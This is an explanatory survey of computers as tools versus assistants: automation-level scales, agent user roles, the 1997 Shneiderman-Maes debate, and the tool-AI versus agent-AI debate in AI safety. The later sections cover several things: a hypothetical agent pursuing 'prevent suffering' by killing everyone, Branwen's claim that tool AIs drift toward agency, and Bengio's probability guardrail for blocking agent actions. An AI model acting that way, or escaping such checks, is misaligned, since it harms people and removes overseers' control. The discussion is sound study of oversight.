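# Computers as Tools and as Assistants in Human Work

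## What makes a computer a tool or an assistant

People use computers at work in two broad ways, as tools and as assistants. Here, a tool is software or a machine that acts only while a person operates it and chooses each step. A pocket calculator, for example, does nothing between keystrokes. An assistant is a system that receives a task and chooses at least some of the steps itself, and the person may do something else while it works. Delegation is handing a task to a person or machine that decides how to do it.

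The difference affects oversight, a person's ability to notice what a machine is doing, judge it and change it in time. People oversee a tool by using it, because nothing happens without them. If they delegate the work to an assistant, they have to keep watch in some other way or go without oversight. Engineers were working on this problem by the 1970s, when they began to put computers into remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The problem has returned with self-driving cars and with AI agents, which are assistants built on a language model that plan and act through other software over many steps. Much ordinary software falls between a tool and an assistant, such as an email program that drafts a reply but leaves the user to press "send".

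### Tool, medium and assistant

Human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, usually starts from a three-part division. Beaudouin-Lafon's *Designing Interaction, not Interfaces* (2004) distinguished the computer as tool, as partner and as medium. As a tool, it extends what a person can do, much as the wheel did for moving heavy loads. He included windows, menus and direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects by fast, reversible steps and sees each result at once. As a partner, the computer takes on tasks that the user delegates through speech or other human-like communication. As a medium, it carries messages between people, as in email, chat and videoconferencing. Each role had its own research community, with human-computer interaction studying tools, artificial intelligence studying partners, and computer-supported cooperative work studying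 media. Beaudouin-Lafon thought that none of the three could absorb the others and that designers would eventually have to combine them.

His collaborator Wendy Mackay calls the partner a servant. In *Human-Computer Partnerships* (2018), she wrote that people delegate to a servant, while a tool empowers them and a medium lets them communicate. She also compared control in three forms of travel: a taxi passenger leaves it to the driver, a motorcyclist has it, and a rider shares it with the horse. Huot (2018), in *Human-Computer Interaction*, described the same division in grammatical persons, calling the tool a "first person" interface, the servant "second person" and the medium "third person".

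Researchers have not agreed on the number of categories. Verplank (2001), in *Interaction Design Sketchbook*, listed six (brain, tool, media, life, vehicle and clothes), and Oulasvirta and Hornbæk, in *What is Interaction*, cite an earlier list of four by Bødker and Kammersgaard (system, tool, dialogue partner and media). The medium, in its plain form, is the easiest to distinguish, since the message arrives as the sender wrote it. The line between tool and assistant is harder to draw. Beaudouin-Lafon's description of the partner ties delegation to human-like communication, but either can easily occur without the other. Someone who says "volume up" to a loudspeaker has delegated nothing, because her voice has only replaced a knob. A thermostat processes no language, but it runs the heating all winter on one instruction.

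### Four questions

Farooq and Grudin (2016), in *Human-Computer Integration*, looked for the difference between a tool and an assistant in what a computer does when nobody is interacting with it. For decades, they wrote, a computer responded to an input, whether a deck of punched cards, a typed command or a click, and then waited for the next one. Software gradually began to act in the background on the user's behalf. A browser, for example, prepares a page before anyone asks for it. In a scenario they wrote, an alarm clock rings sixteen minutes early because bad weather will slow the drive to work.

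Farooq and Grudin use cooking to illustrate the difference between an assistant and a partner. A couple who hire a cook and specify the week's menu have an assistant. A husband who notices that the vegetables will spoil, proposes a stir-fry instead of burgers and asks his wife to chop is a partner. The cook and the husband both choose steps, but the husband also takes the initiative. Farooq and Grudin reserve the word "partner" for the husband's role, while Beaudouin-Lafon's use of the word covers both.

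It helps to split the matter into four questions that one can ask of any system:

1. Who starts the action?
2. Who chooses the steps?
3. Must a person attend while it runs?
4. Can a person stop it before it takes effect?

With a drawing program, the person starts each action, chooses each step, has to be present, and can stop at any moment by doing nothing further. At the other extreme, software detects a need, works out what to do about it, and does it while the user sleeps. Between these extremes, the user's control and presence vary independently. Punched-card programs did unattended work, meaning work a machine does while no person is watching it, but they were not assistants because a programmer had fixed every step beforehand. Automatic spelling correction starts by itself and picks the replacement word, but the writer is present and can change the word back before anyone else reads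 it.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known attempt to put such differences in order is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report from the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is about the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, and particularly about supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and steps in when needed. An operator using one experimental arm from the same laboratory could guide every movement by hand, or store a series of commands (take the nut off the bolt, put it in the box) and run them all with a single button. An engineer therefore had to decide how much of a job to give to the computer.

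Sheridan and Verplank answered with ten levels. Most later writers use the condensed wording that appeared in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lays out the complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
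4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform her.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The steps between these levels differ in kind. At levels 2 to 4 the computer only gives advice, and a person who ignores it loses nothing else. Silence counts as refusal at level 5 but as consent at level 6. From level 7 upwards the action has already happened, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns about it. The scale does not cover who started the action, because it begins once there is something to decide.

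A single scale of automation gives one number to a whole task, but most tasks have several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A smoke alarm gathers and analyses information automatically but leaves the household to decide and act. With a washing machine, the owner looks at the clothes and chooses a programme, and the machine does the washing. How automated either appliance is therefore depends on the stage. They meant the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, arguing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

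Both schemes are still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its own five levels to ranges on the Sheridan-Verplank scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts AI agents by risk, traces the development of automation levels from the undersea report through the four stages to the car industry's levels of driving automation. But long use is weak evidence that the categories fit what people do. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex real systems, so predictions may not match observations. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to using a single scale and replaces it with two dimensions, automation and human control, so that a design can score high on both. The levels are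 safest as a description of what a design permits, not of how closely the operator is paying attention.

### The user's role

Language-model agents prompted new scales of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that this role can change while the model, its software and the computer it runs on stay the same, the paper follows one request through all five levels: a user asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

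The operator does the planning herself. When she opens a browser, the agent suggests search queries; when she highlights a concept, it looks up the literature; and when she starts to write code, it offers completions. It acts on its suggestions only after she approves them.

A computer acting as a collaborator shares the work with its user. For example, an agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. She gives it the reports to read and handles the hypotheses and data herself. When it hits a paywall, it notifies her, and she tells it to skip the article. She can take over its part of the job at any time, such as when it starts to invent references.

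When a user acts as a consultant, the agent leads. It asks her which areas of the literature to explore further and revises its plan in response to her comments. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to take over the work or edit what it produces.

The approver sees the agent's plan but has no say in it. The agent involves her only when it cannot proceed alone or needs her approval, on matters such as a login, a key for a paid service, or the format of the final report. Feng and colleagues use the report format to contrast the approver with the consultant. The agent asks a consultant an open question about what she wants from the report, whereas it shows an approver a format it has already selected and asks her to accept or reject it.

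The observer can read a log of the agent's activity. Her one control is an emergency switch that turns everything off.

These terms are easy to confuse with those of an earlier scale. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and co-authors ranked autonomy from no AI through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert to AI as an agent. Those names describe the machine, so a "consultant" is a system that gives substantial help when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the same word for a person whom the system consults. Morris and co-authors also treat rising capability as opening up the higher levels of autonomy, but Feng and colleagues reply that a capable model makes a better agent at every level, including the lowest.

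### Autonomy, capability and access

Capability, autonomy and breadth of access often occur together, but they are separate properties. Capability is how well a system does a task. Autonomy is how far it may work without a person's involvement. Breadth of access, which Feng and colleagues call agency, is what the system can see and change. An agent that scores well on every test but has to consult its user before each action has high capability and low autonomy. A ten-line script that buys the same train ticket every Monday without supervision has high autonomy but hardly any capability. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, doing large volumes of sums. Its autonomy is high even though its access is narrow. Another agent may have access to many programs but low autonomy, because it regularly stops to ask for feedback.

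Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, develop this for public offices and other regulated settings. They keep the five user roles and add five levels of access. At the first level, an agent only reasons and drafts from the text it receives. At the second it can use safe local software, at the third it can read outside sources, and at the fourth it can write things that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending record. At the fifth it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as a final submission, an entry in an official register, or a payment. They point out that a person's approval does not make an action any easier to reverse.

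The two scales can combine in ways that the words "tool" and "assistant" do not suggest. Safin and Balta use "supertool" for a system that can update a database or send out a formal notice. It is powerful, but it is still a tool because an official must trigger each step. Their "autonomous monitor" is a fairly harmless assistant. It scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries to an internal page, but it cannot alter any official record.

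Unlike Feng and colleagues, they argue that a designer who raises one of the two properties should usually lower the other, even though the two may be independent in principle, because an agent that works alone has fewer people to catch its mistakes. The reasoning is plausible, but the curves they draw to illustrate it are, as they acknowledge, a sketch, and are not based on measurements.

Measuring autonomy separately is awkward. Feng and colleagues propose letting an agent attempt a set of tasks alone and, if it misses a chosen success rate, adding more of the user's help in each round until it passes. The help it needs determines its level. This test is closer to measuring how much autonomy an agent can handle than how much it has. A poor agent that its developers have set to run unattended would fail the first rounds and receive a low rating, even though nobody is involved in its daily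 use.

### One train ticket, bought five ways

Suppose a passenger has a meeting in another city on Thursday morning. Software can help her get there in at least five ways.

With a blank web form, a traveller opens the railway's site, enters the stations and date, looks through the timetable, picks a train and pays. With a self-filling form, she opens the same page, finds her stations, discount card, payment details and the train she took last time already filled in, checks them and presses one button. With a shortlist, the software finds a meeting in her calendar, sends her three possible tickets without her asking, and buys the one she taps. In a purchase with a veto, the software chooses one ticket and tells her it will buy it in an hour unless she cancels. In a purchase with a receipt, it buys the ticket and tells her afterwards.

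| | Who starts? | Who chooses? | Must she attend? | Can she stop it before it buys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank form | Passenger | Passenger | Yes | Yes |
| Self-filling form | Passenger | Software fills in, passenger corrects | Yes | Yes |
| Shortlist | Software | Software narrows, passenger picks | Yes, to pick | Yes |
| Purchase with a veto | Software | Software | No | Yes, for an hour |
| Purchase with a receipt | Software | Software | No | No |

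The four answers change at different points. The software starts the process from the shortlist onward. It gradually takes over choosing the steps, from the self-filling form to the purchase with a veto. Her attention stops being necessary at the veto, because before that point she has to act to get a ticket. She loses the chance to stop the purchase last, when all she gets is a receipt.

Even this order depends partly on the details of the example. If she had typed "find me a train for Thursday", she would have started the shortlist herself, and the other three answers in that row would stay the same. The veto is useful only if she sees the message in time. If she spends the hour on a plane with her phone off, a purchase with a veto is no different from a purchase with a receipt. And if the railway refunds tickets freely for a day, the receipt gives her much of the control that the veto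 did. Software that held a seat without paying for it would stay at Safin and Balta's level for easily undone changes, while a non-refundable payment belongs at the top.

The published scales divide the series differently again. Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts the blank form with its full timetable at level 2, the shortlist at level 3, the self-filling form at level 5, the purchase with a veto at level 6 and the purchase with a receipt at level 7. The shortlist ranks below the self-filling form because it only narrows the options, while the form presents one complete order and places it once the user approves. Yet most people would probably call the shortlist more assistant-like, since the program that made it had detected the meeting. The scale measures how much of the decision the computer has settled, regardless of whose idea the journey was.

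Of the four stages, acting was automated from the start, since even with the blank form the railway's computers take the money and issue the ticket. The software takes over gathering and analysing with the shortlist, and deciding with the veto. In the user roles of Feng and colleagues, the passenger is an operator with the self-filling form, roughly a consultant with the shortlist, and an observer when she gets a receipt. The purchase with a veto fits none of these roles well, because an approver has to say yes before anything happens and an observer can only switch the whole agent off. Safin and Balta, who adapted the roles, let their observer intervene, so the veto would fit at their top level. Both papers call the observer role "level 5", but it gives the user more control in Safin and Balta's version.

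### Why the boundary blurs

The point in this series at which the tool becomes an assistant depends on the criterion. By the definition at the start, it becomes one as soon as the software chooses any of the steps, which already happens in a small way when it fills in a form automatically. A passenger who cares mainly about her money would place the change at the veto or later.

A program can also switch between being a tool and an assistant within a single session. Farooq and Grudin describe TurboTax, an American program for filing income tax. It asks the filer questions about her life and does the calculations, and for long stretches she assists the program by looking up figures it needs. She can also leave the interview and fill in the forms directly, using the program as a tool. Farooq and Grudin compare this range of interactions to ordering in a restaurant, where one guest picks a dish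 from the menu, another gets a recommendation from the waiter, and a regular asks the owner to choose.

Calling a system an "agent" does not settle whether it is a tool or an assistant. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition in the research literature, and the companies that sell agents stress different things. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasizes delegation. Anthropic's emphasizes who chooses the steps, describing language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Neither definition covers whether a user has to watch the agent or can stop it in time. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how much the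 agent would do.

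## The case for control and the case for delegation

The best-known argument over whether computers should be tools or assistants took place in 1997, when Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences. Their *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, and Maes for software agents, by which she meant programs that learn a user's preferences and act on them.

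The organisers presented the two speakers as opponents. The press release from CHI 97 (1997), the second conference, summarised the case against agents by saying that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. But both speakers had already looked for common ground two years earlier, on the panel *Dealing with complexity*, subtitled "uniting agents and direct manipulation" (Riecken, Maes and colleagues, 1995).

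### Direct manipulation

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 to describe successful systems that already existed. His principles in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* require visible objects and small, quick, reversible steps. They also require that the user point at things or press labelled buttons rather than learn a command language. In the debate, he said the display should update within 100 milliseconds.

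A person who drags a slider and sees the result a tenth of a second later can tell that her action caused it. Because each step is small, she knows which one went wrong, and she can experiment because she can undo it. Over time, she learns to predict what the program will do. Shneiderman's argument for control depends on this ability, because a person who knows what her actions will produce can accept responsibility for them. He told the audience that responsibility would be the central issue of the debate.

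His main example was FilmFinder, a program that displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots. The horizontal axis showed the year, the vertical axis showed popularity in video shops, and the colour showed the type of film. A user could drag a slider to remove films that were too long, press a button to keep only the dramas, and zoom in on recent hits. When fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared, and clicking one opened a card with a description and the cast.

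Shneiderman's best argument against agents came from a similar display. His group plotted 4,700 cases from Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice by the offender's age and the number of days that staff took to decide on a treatment plan. Many cases had passed the 25-day limit. The plot also had some odd yellow lines, which the group took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found drug possession cases that all came from one county on one day. The police had made a series of drug arrests, and staff had put all the offenders on treatment plans at the same time. Shneiderman argued that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything that an eye can pick up in a tenth of a second. That was a fair objection to the agents of 1997, most of which matched keywords or followed a user's rules. It has less force against a language model that can explore data without a list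 of patterns to look for, although someone still has to judge whether an odd pattern is a bug or a real event.

The experimental support was narrower than the argument. Shneiderman reported that people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for house-hunters than with natural-language queries. This shows that sliders were faster than the typed questions of the early 1990s, but the experiments didn't compare using sliders with leaving the search to an agent and doing something else.

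Shneiderman favoured automation that users set up themselves. A driver who tunes a car radio to a station and holds down a button has programmed the radio by direct manipulation. He wanted office software to work the same way, letting users record a routine as they performed it once and then replay it. He was more doubtful about programs that guess the routine. One such program, Eager, watched for repeated actions and displayed a small smiling cat when it was ready to take over. Its designer, Allen Cypher, tested it on seven people and had success with two specific tasks, but the approach proved difficult to generalise. Shneiderman thought users would quickly stop trusting a program that guessed wrong even occasionally.

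### Why Maes wanted agents

Maes named four properties that distinguish a software agent from ordinary software. An agent is personalised, with a record of one user's habits and interests. It is proactive, so it can offer something the user did not request. It is long-lived, and keeps running while the user does other things. It is also adaptive, and adjusts as the user's interests change.

Maes thought people needed such software because computing had changed since the 1970s, when designers invented the prevailing style of interface. At that time one person typically used one computer, and every file was where that person had put it. By 1997 people were also using computers to reach the World Wide Web, which changed constantly and had no overall structure, so Maes doubted that anyone could display it the way FilmFinder displayed films. The new users were not specialists, and many could not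 program a video recorder. They also had more and more to keep track of. Maes argued that beyond a certain workload people have to delegate, even if they could do each task themselves.

Most of the agents Maes described only made suggestions. Letizia, for example, looked ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out those that matched the user's interests. Kasbah's agents went further and bought and sold goods. A student with a U2 album to sell could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, finish within two months, and keep the price high until near the end. The agent then negotiated with other people's agents in an online marketplace. Maes's group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing a trial for the 15,000 people at MIT.

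Maes replied to Shneiderman's point about good interfaces by saying that people don't want to do some jobs even with a perfect one. If her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't fix it. She would take it to a mechanic, tell him what needed repairing and leave the method to him. She accepted that she would learn nothing about cars that way, and preferred to spend the time learning something else. She also denied that delegating means giving up all control, since the car's owner leaves the details to the mechanic but still decides what needs doing.

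### What they agreed on

Maes began by saying that agents do not replace direct manipulation. An agent operates a program on the user's behalf, and the user still needs a good interface for everything the agent fails to predict. She proposed combining her work with Shneiderman's in a version of FilmFinder that would learn a viewer's tastes and highlight the parts of the display most likely to interest that viewer. On her closing slide, which Shneiderman said he could have written himself, she wrote that users should understand their agents and be able to control them.

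He conceded "half a point" in return. Software could adapt to its user, he said, as long as the adaptation took place below a surface that the user could predict. When people save a file, the computer makes complicated decisions about where on the disk to put it, but they only need to know that they can get it back. A car's engine adjusts to temperature and fuel mixture while the accelerator pedal works the same way every day. Firefly, a service from Maes's company, recommended entertainment by comparing its users' tastes, and he was happy for it to work on this principle. He had searched its website for the word "agent" without finding it, and he liked that people made their choices by clicking.

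The two also agreed that on-screen characters had mostly failed, and neither expected much from speech except when people's hands were busy. Shneiderman went further, saying that natural-language interaction had not succeeded. He was right about the products he named, such as Lotus HAL for spreadsheets, but language models mean his general conclusion no longer holds. Designers who followed his advice in 1997 would have built better software for the next two decades, but would then have had to reconsider that advice.

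Maes thought much of her remaining disagreement with Shneiderman came from the problems they chose. He studied trained people working with orderly data, while she studied casual users on the Web. This difference explains why both had convincing demonstrations, and it suggests that the choice between control and delegation should depend on the task. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research took that approach two years later when he combined the two methods.

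### Who took the blurred photographs

Shneiderman and Maes did not settle the question of responsibility. Shneiderman objected to the phrase "intelligent, autonomous agents" because he thought it made the computer look like the responsible party, as newspapers often did when they reported computer failures. He insisted that a programmer or an operator was always the cause. He also thought the phrase made designers careless, because a designer who imagines a clever assistant may leave out the display that would let a person monitor it. He complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision of agents as a topic. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but saw no reason to treat agents differently from other software.

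Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat used that camera to photograph the debate, and when Shneiderman later looked through the slides, almost all of them were out of focus. The camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat did not know this and had pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the responsibility among himself, for giving poor instructions, Wexelblat, as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer, for a design that gave too little feedback.

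Shneiderman told the story as a warning about agents, but it supports Maes on the narrower question of vocabulary. Maes had called the camera an agent, and Shneiderman still had no trouble dividing the responsibility among people. The story does support Shneiderman on feedback. Wexelblat took one bad picture after another because nothing showed him where the camera was focusing, and he couldn't see the mistakes until the film was developed. A sharp preview would have shown him the error in time to correct it. It would take an experiment to find out whether the word "agent" by itself makes people feel less responsible, and neither speaker offered one.

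### How cheap does an error have to be?

A member of the audience asked how the two positions applied to hospitals and cockpits. Shneiderman answered that people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed, so the system has to be simple and predictable. Otherwise, he said, they switch off automation that might have helped them. Maes said she had deliberately worked on less critical tasks, where a mistake such as recommending the wrong web page is "not a big deal". She expected it would be very hard to build agents that were always right, but believed that a very large set of tasks did not require that accuracy.

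This limit is reasonable, but it excludes more than it seems to. A bad recommendation does little harm because the user sees it and ignores it. If the agent fails to recommend a page she needed, she may never find out. The same program is riskier when it filters her mail, because a single hidden message might be a job offer. The harm an error does therefore depends on whether she notices it, as well as on the subject matter.

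Maes also compared software agents to travel agents and mechanics, whose mistakes can be serious. A ticket for the wrong day can be expensive, and a mechanic's mistake with the brakes can kill someone. People still delegate to mechanics, partly because mechanics have training, a reputation and a legal duty to do the job properly, and because the owner can test the brakes before driving on the motorway. The software agents of 1997 had none of these safeguards, so people's willingness to delegate serious work to mechanics is no reason to think they could safely delegate it to a program.

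Kasbah suggests a better answer, which is to limit the harm an agent can do. The seller's floor of $9 meant that the agent could sell the album for at most $3 less than her asking price, no matter how badly it bargained. If it failed to sell the album, she would be back where she started. She had to trust its judgement only within that range. Limits of this kind can make errors minor in a task where they would otherwise be serious, so Maes's case extends to any task where someone can set and enforce them. Such limits are much harder to set for a medical decision or a letter to an angry client.

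Her argument from overload creates a further difficulty, because the tasks that weigh most on busy people, such as taxes, contracts and the care of relatives, often have serious consequences. If people delegate only what is harmless to get wrong, they may save time on second-hand records but still have just as much to worry about.

### The chauffeur and the player piano

Dan Bricklin, who co-created VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, objected to the ideal of the assistant itself. He wrote an essay answering Kai-Fu Lee of Microsoft, who had said he dreamed of a computer that would be an assistant to its user. A weblog post, *The "Computer as Assistant" Fallacy* (2001), quoted the essay in April 2001, and Bricklin later reprinted it in *Tools*, a book chapter, with other essays that favor tools such as the screwdriver and the piano over the robot butler. He found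 Lee's dream strange because nobody asks for the next generation of cars to be like chauffeurs. Buyers ask about responsiveness, comfort, power, cargo space and safety, he wrote, and they accept that they will have to learn to drive, and he regarded learning to use difficult things as part of being human.

The first of these claims looks weaker now that several companies sell rides in self-driving cars, but Bricklin also made a more careful argument. The programmer John D. Cook heard him in an interview and wrote in a blog post, *Would you rather have a chauffeur or a Ferrari?* (2009), that people want computers they can use actively or computers they don't notice, and dislike what lies in between. Bricklin replied in the comments that by "chauffeur" he meant a system that does the job in a way the user cannot inspect and has to trust. By "Ferrari" he meant a responsive system that gives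 fine control to anyone who wants it, even if they mostly use it for routine tasks. He granted that people often want a computer to carry on without them, but he objected to software that leaves them stuck with whatever its developer thought they would want.

In this form, Bricklin's view is close to Maes's requirement that users be able to bypass their agents. But Bricklin would start with the controls and let people ignore them. Maes would start with the agent, which demands more of users because they have to notice when to overrule it. One of Cook's readers suggested a less flattering explanation for the appeal of control. Clients often asked him for a program that did everything difficult but left them a few unimportant steps, and he suspected that they wanted to feel they were still needed.

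Twenty years before the debate, Alan Kay had proposed a different division of work between people and computers. He was designing personal computers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where about 250 children and 50 adults had tried his group's programming language, Smalltalk. In *Microelectronics and the Personal Computer* (Scientific American, 1977), he wrote that the children had helped the group find an ethic: "Do not automate the work you are engaged in, only the materials." By this rule, people who like to draw should program the computer to give them new paints, and people who like to play music should build a new instrument, not a player piano.

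To show what this makes possible, Kay described a professional artist who spent several months at the laboratory. The artist first programmed copies of the tools he used on paper. Eventually he found he could use the screen, which he could erase instantly, to make textures that ink and paint could not produce. If he had asked a program for a finished picture, he would have had no reason to discover these textures.

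But Kay's advice begins with "if you like to". It applies to work that a person values doing, and is little help with work that she only wants finished. Maes did not want to become a better mechanic, and a player piano suits someone who wants music at a party. People also differ in what they count as work and what they count as materials. An accountant may treat a tidy set of figures as raw material for her advice, while for the bookkeeper who produced them they were the work. So the advice helps an individual decide what to keep for herself, but a designer cannot use it to decide which functions to automate for everybody.

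In the same article, Kay gave a warning that applies whether or not people enjoy the work. He was disturbed that many organisations not only based decisions on computer models but took their decisions from them. He wrote that people tend to put faith in things they do not fully understand, and compared this to the belief that whatever appears in black and white must be true.

### High automation with high control

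Shneiderman later rejected the choice between control and automation. A chart in his *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts them on separate axes. A bicycle has little automation and much human control. An airbag has much automation and almost no human control, since nobody could react fast enough to operate it. A clock has little of either. He wanted designers to aim for high levels of both.

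One of his examples is the digital camera, which corrects the failure of 1997. It sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer sees the result on the screen before she takes the picture, can tap a different face to move the focus, and can delete the picture. Another example is the pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain relief. The patient presses a button when she needs more, the pump blocks doses above a safe limit, and staff can monitor the treatment.

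The two properties coexist in these designs because each machine automates one part of a task and leaves another to a person who is there when it matters. The camera focuses automatically, for example, while the photographer chooses the picture. Shneiderman's chart is less informative about software that works through a long task while its user is elsewhere. Such software may have a stop button, an activity log and many settings, so a designer could fairly rate its human control as high, but a user who does not look until the work is finished has had little control in practice.

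### Tool AI

The same dispute arose in AI safety, where the stakes were higher. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. He argued that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it has no aim of its own, and he still does the driving.

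*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a body of data. A tool AI then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and other actions that would also score highly. An agent AI carries out the action. If someone asked for a way to prevent human suffering, an agent might start killing everybody. A tool might list that plan alongside one to cure all disease, and the person would choose the cure.

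Karnofsky pointed out that almost all existing software could work as a tool. Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each instead of speaking one. But the Watson example also shows that the difference between a tool and an agent is small. Karnofsky wrote out a tool AI as a short program that scored every possible action in a loop and reported the best one in its last line. It would become an agent if that line executed the action instead.

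In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, classed the proposal as a "planning Oracle", a machine that answers questions by producing plans. Karnofsky had wanted to avoid that comparison because he associated oracles with a hostile intelligence locked in a box, and he thought a tool would have no wish to get out. Even if he was right about that, his safeguard depends on whether the user can judge the plan. A driver can check a route because it consists of roads and a travel time, but nobody can check a thousand-step plan for an economy in the same way, and the summary the user sees comes from the machine that made the plan. Shneiderman's condition that people can predict the results of their actions would fail here, even though a human gives the final order.

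### Branwen's prediction and Bengio's alternative

The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He granted that people could build tool AIs but predicted that they wouldn't keep using them, partly for economic reasons. He argued that having a person approve every recommendation is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its software act will outcompete one that doesn't. In share trading, for example, the price may have moved before anyone reads the advice.

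He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a calculation will learn more than one that waits for a person to supply its data. On this view, a developer who removes a system's ability to act makes it a worse tool for answering questions. Later versions of the argument rely less on competition and more on the claim that agency tends to appear in any sufficiently capable general system, because a model trained only to predict text can also produce the next command for a computer to run.

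In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors revived the idea of a non-agentic system. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities, so the system would keep several explanations open when the data fit more than one.

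Karnofsky's tool starts by searching for the action that maximises something, while Bengio's system starts by estimating what is true. A user could ask it how likely a proposed action is to cause serious harm, and the proposal includes using these estimates as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the probability is above a set threshold. The guardrail is partly a concession to Branwen's point, because it assumes that other developers will build agents. It also avoids some of the competition he described, since a company could keep its agent and add the guardrail. But the guardrail would still take time and block some useful actions, so companies would have a reason to weaken it. The paper set out a research programme rather than a finished system, which leaves open whether a Scientist AI could match the knowledge of the agents it was supposed to check.

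### What companies built

Since the start of 2025, products have moved in the direction that Branwen predicted. In January OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had become popular for answering in text, released Operator, which clicked and typed in a web browser to carry out its user's errands. In February Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and coding agents have since become a major use of language models. Both companies made the change by training the same kind of model they already had to use other software and giving it access to that software, which fits the view that little separates a tool from an agent.

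This is good evidence that Branwen predicted the direction correctly, but weaker evidence that he identified the cause. Competition may have pushed companies towards agents, but models had also become reliable enough for agents to be worth selling, and customers may have wanted errands done, as Maes expected. The companies also kept people involved. Operator handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and asked for approval before it placed an order. If Branwen is right that waiting for people puts companies at a disadvantage, these approval prompts should become rarer wherever rivals can do without them. Whether they do is a stricter test of his argument than the number of products called agents.

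His claim about intelligence gets some support from the research assistants that several companies released in the same period. OpenAI's deep research, from February 2025, spends several minutes or more searching the Web, opening pages and changing its plan based on what it finds, then gives the user a report with references. The result fits Karnofsky's definition of a tool, since it is a summary that leaves the decision to a person. But deep research chooses dozens of steps by itself while preparing the report, and this makes the report better.

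## How software decides whether to act, ask or wait

Two years after Shneiderman and Maes debated control and delegation, Eric Horvitz proposed that software could choose between the two case by case. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) lists twelve principles for mixed-initiative interaction, in which the user and the software can each take the next step in a shared task. The central principle is that software should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting when it is uncertain what the user wants. It should also ask the user a question when the answer is worth the interruption, make its services easy to start and dismiss, and do less if that is all it can do correctly. In 2026 a University of Wisconsin course taught by Mutlu still presented the paper as the "foundational framework" for software that acts unprompted.

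### What Lookout did with a message

Horvitz's test system, Lookout, ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, a program for email and calendars. When someone received an invitation to lunch, Lookout tried to open her calendar, find the day, and enter the time and subject, which she otherwise had to do herself.

When she opened a message, Lookout analysed the text to estimate how likely she was to want to see her calendar or make an appointment. It used a support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two classes of examples. Horvitz's group had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar and half irrelevant. Lookout could also keep learning from its user by storing a message as another relevant example if she opened the calendar soon after reading it.

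Depending on the probability, Lookout did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or went ahead. If it went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time, counting from when the sender had written it, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today. It then filled in an appointment, which she could correct before saving. If it found no definite time, it showed her the most likely day, week or month. Even a wrong guess usually left her near the right page of the calendar.

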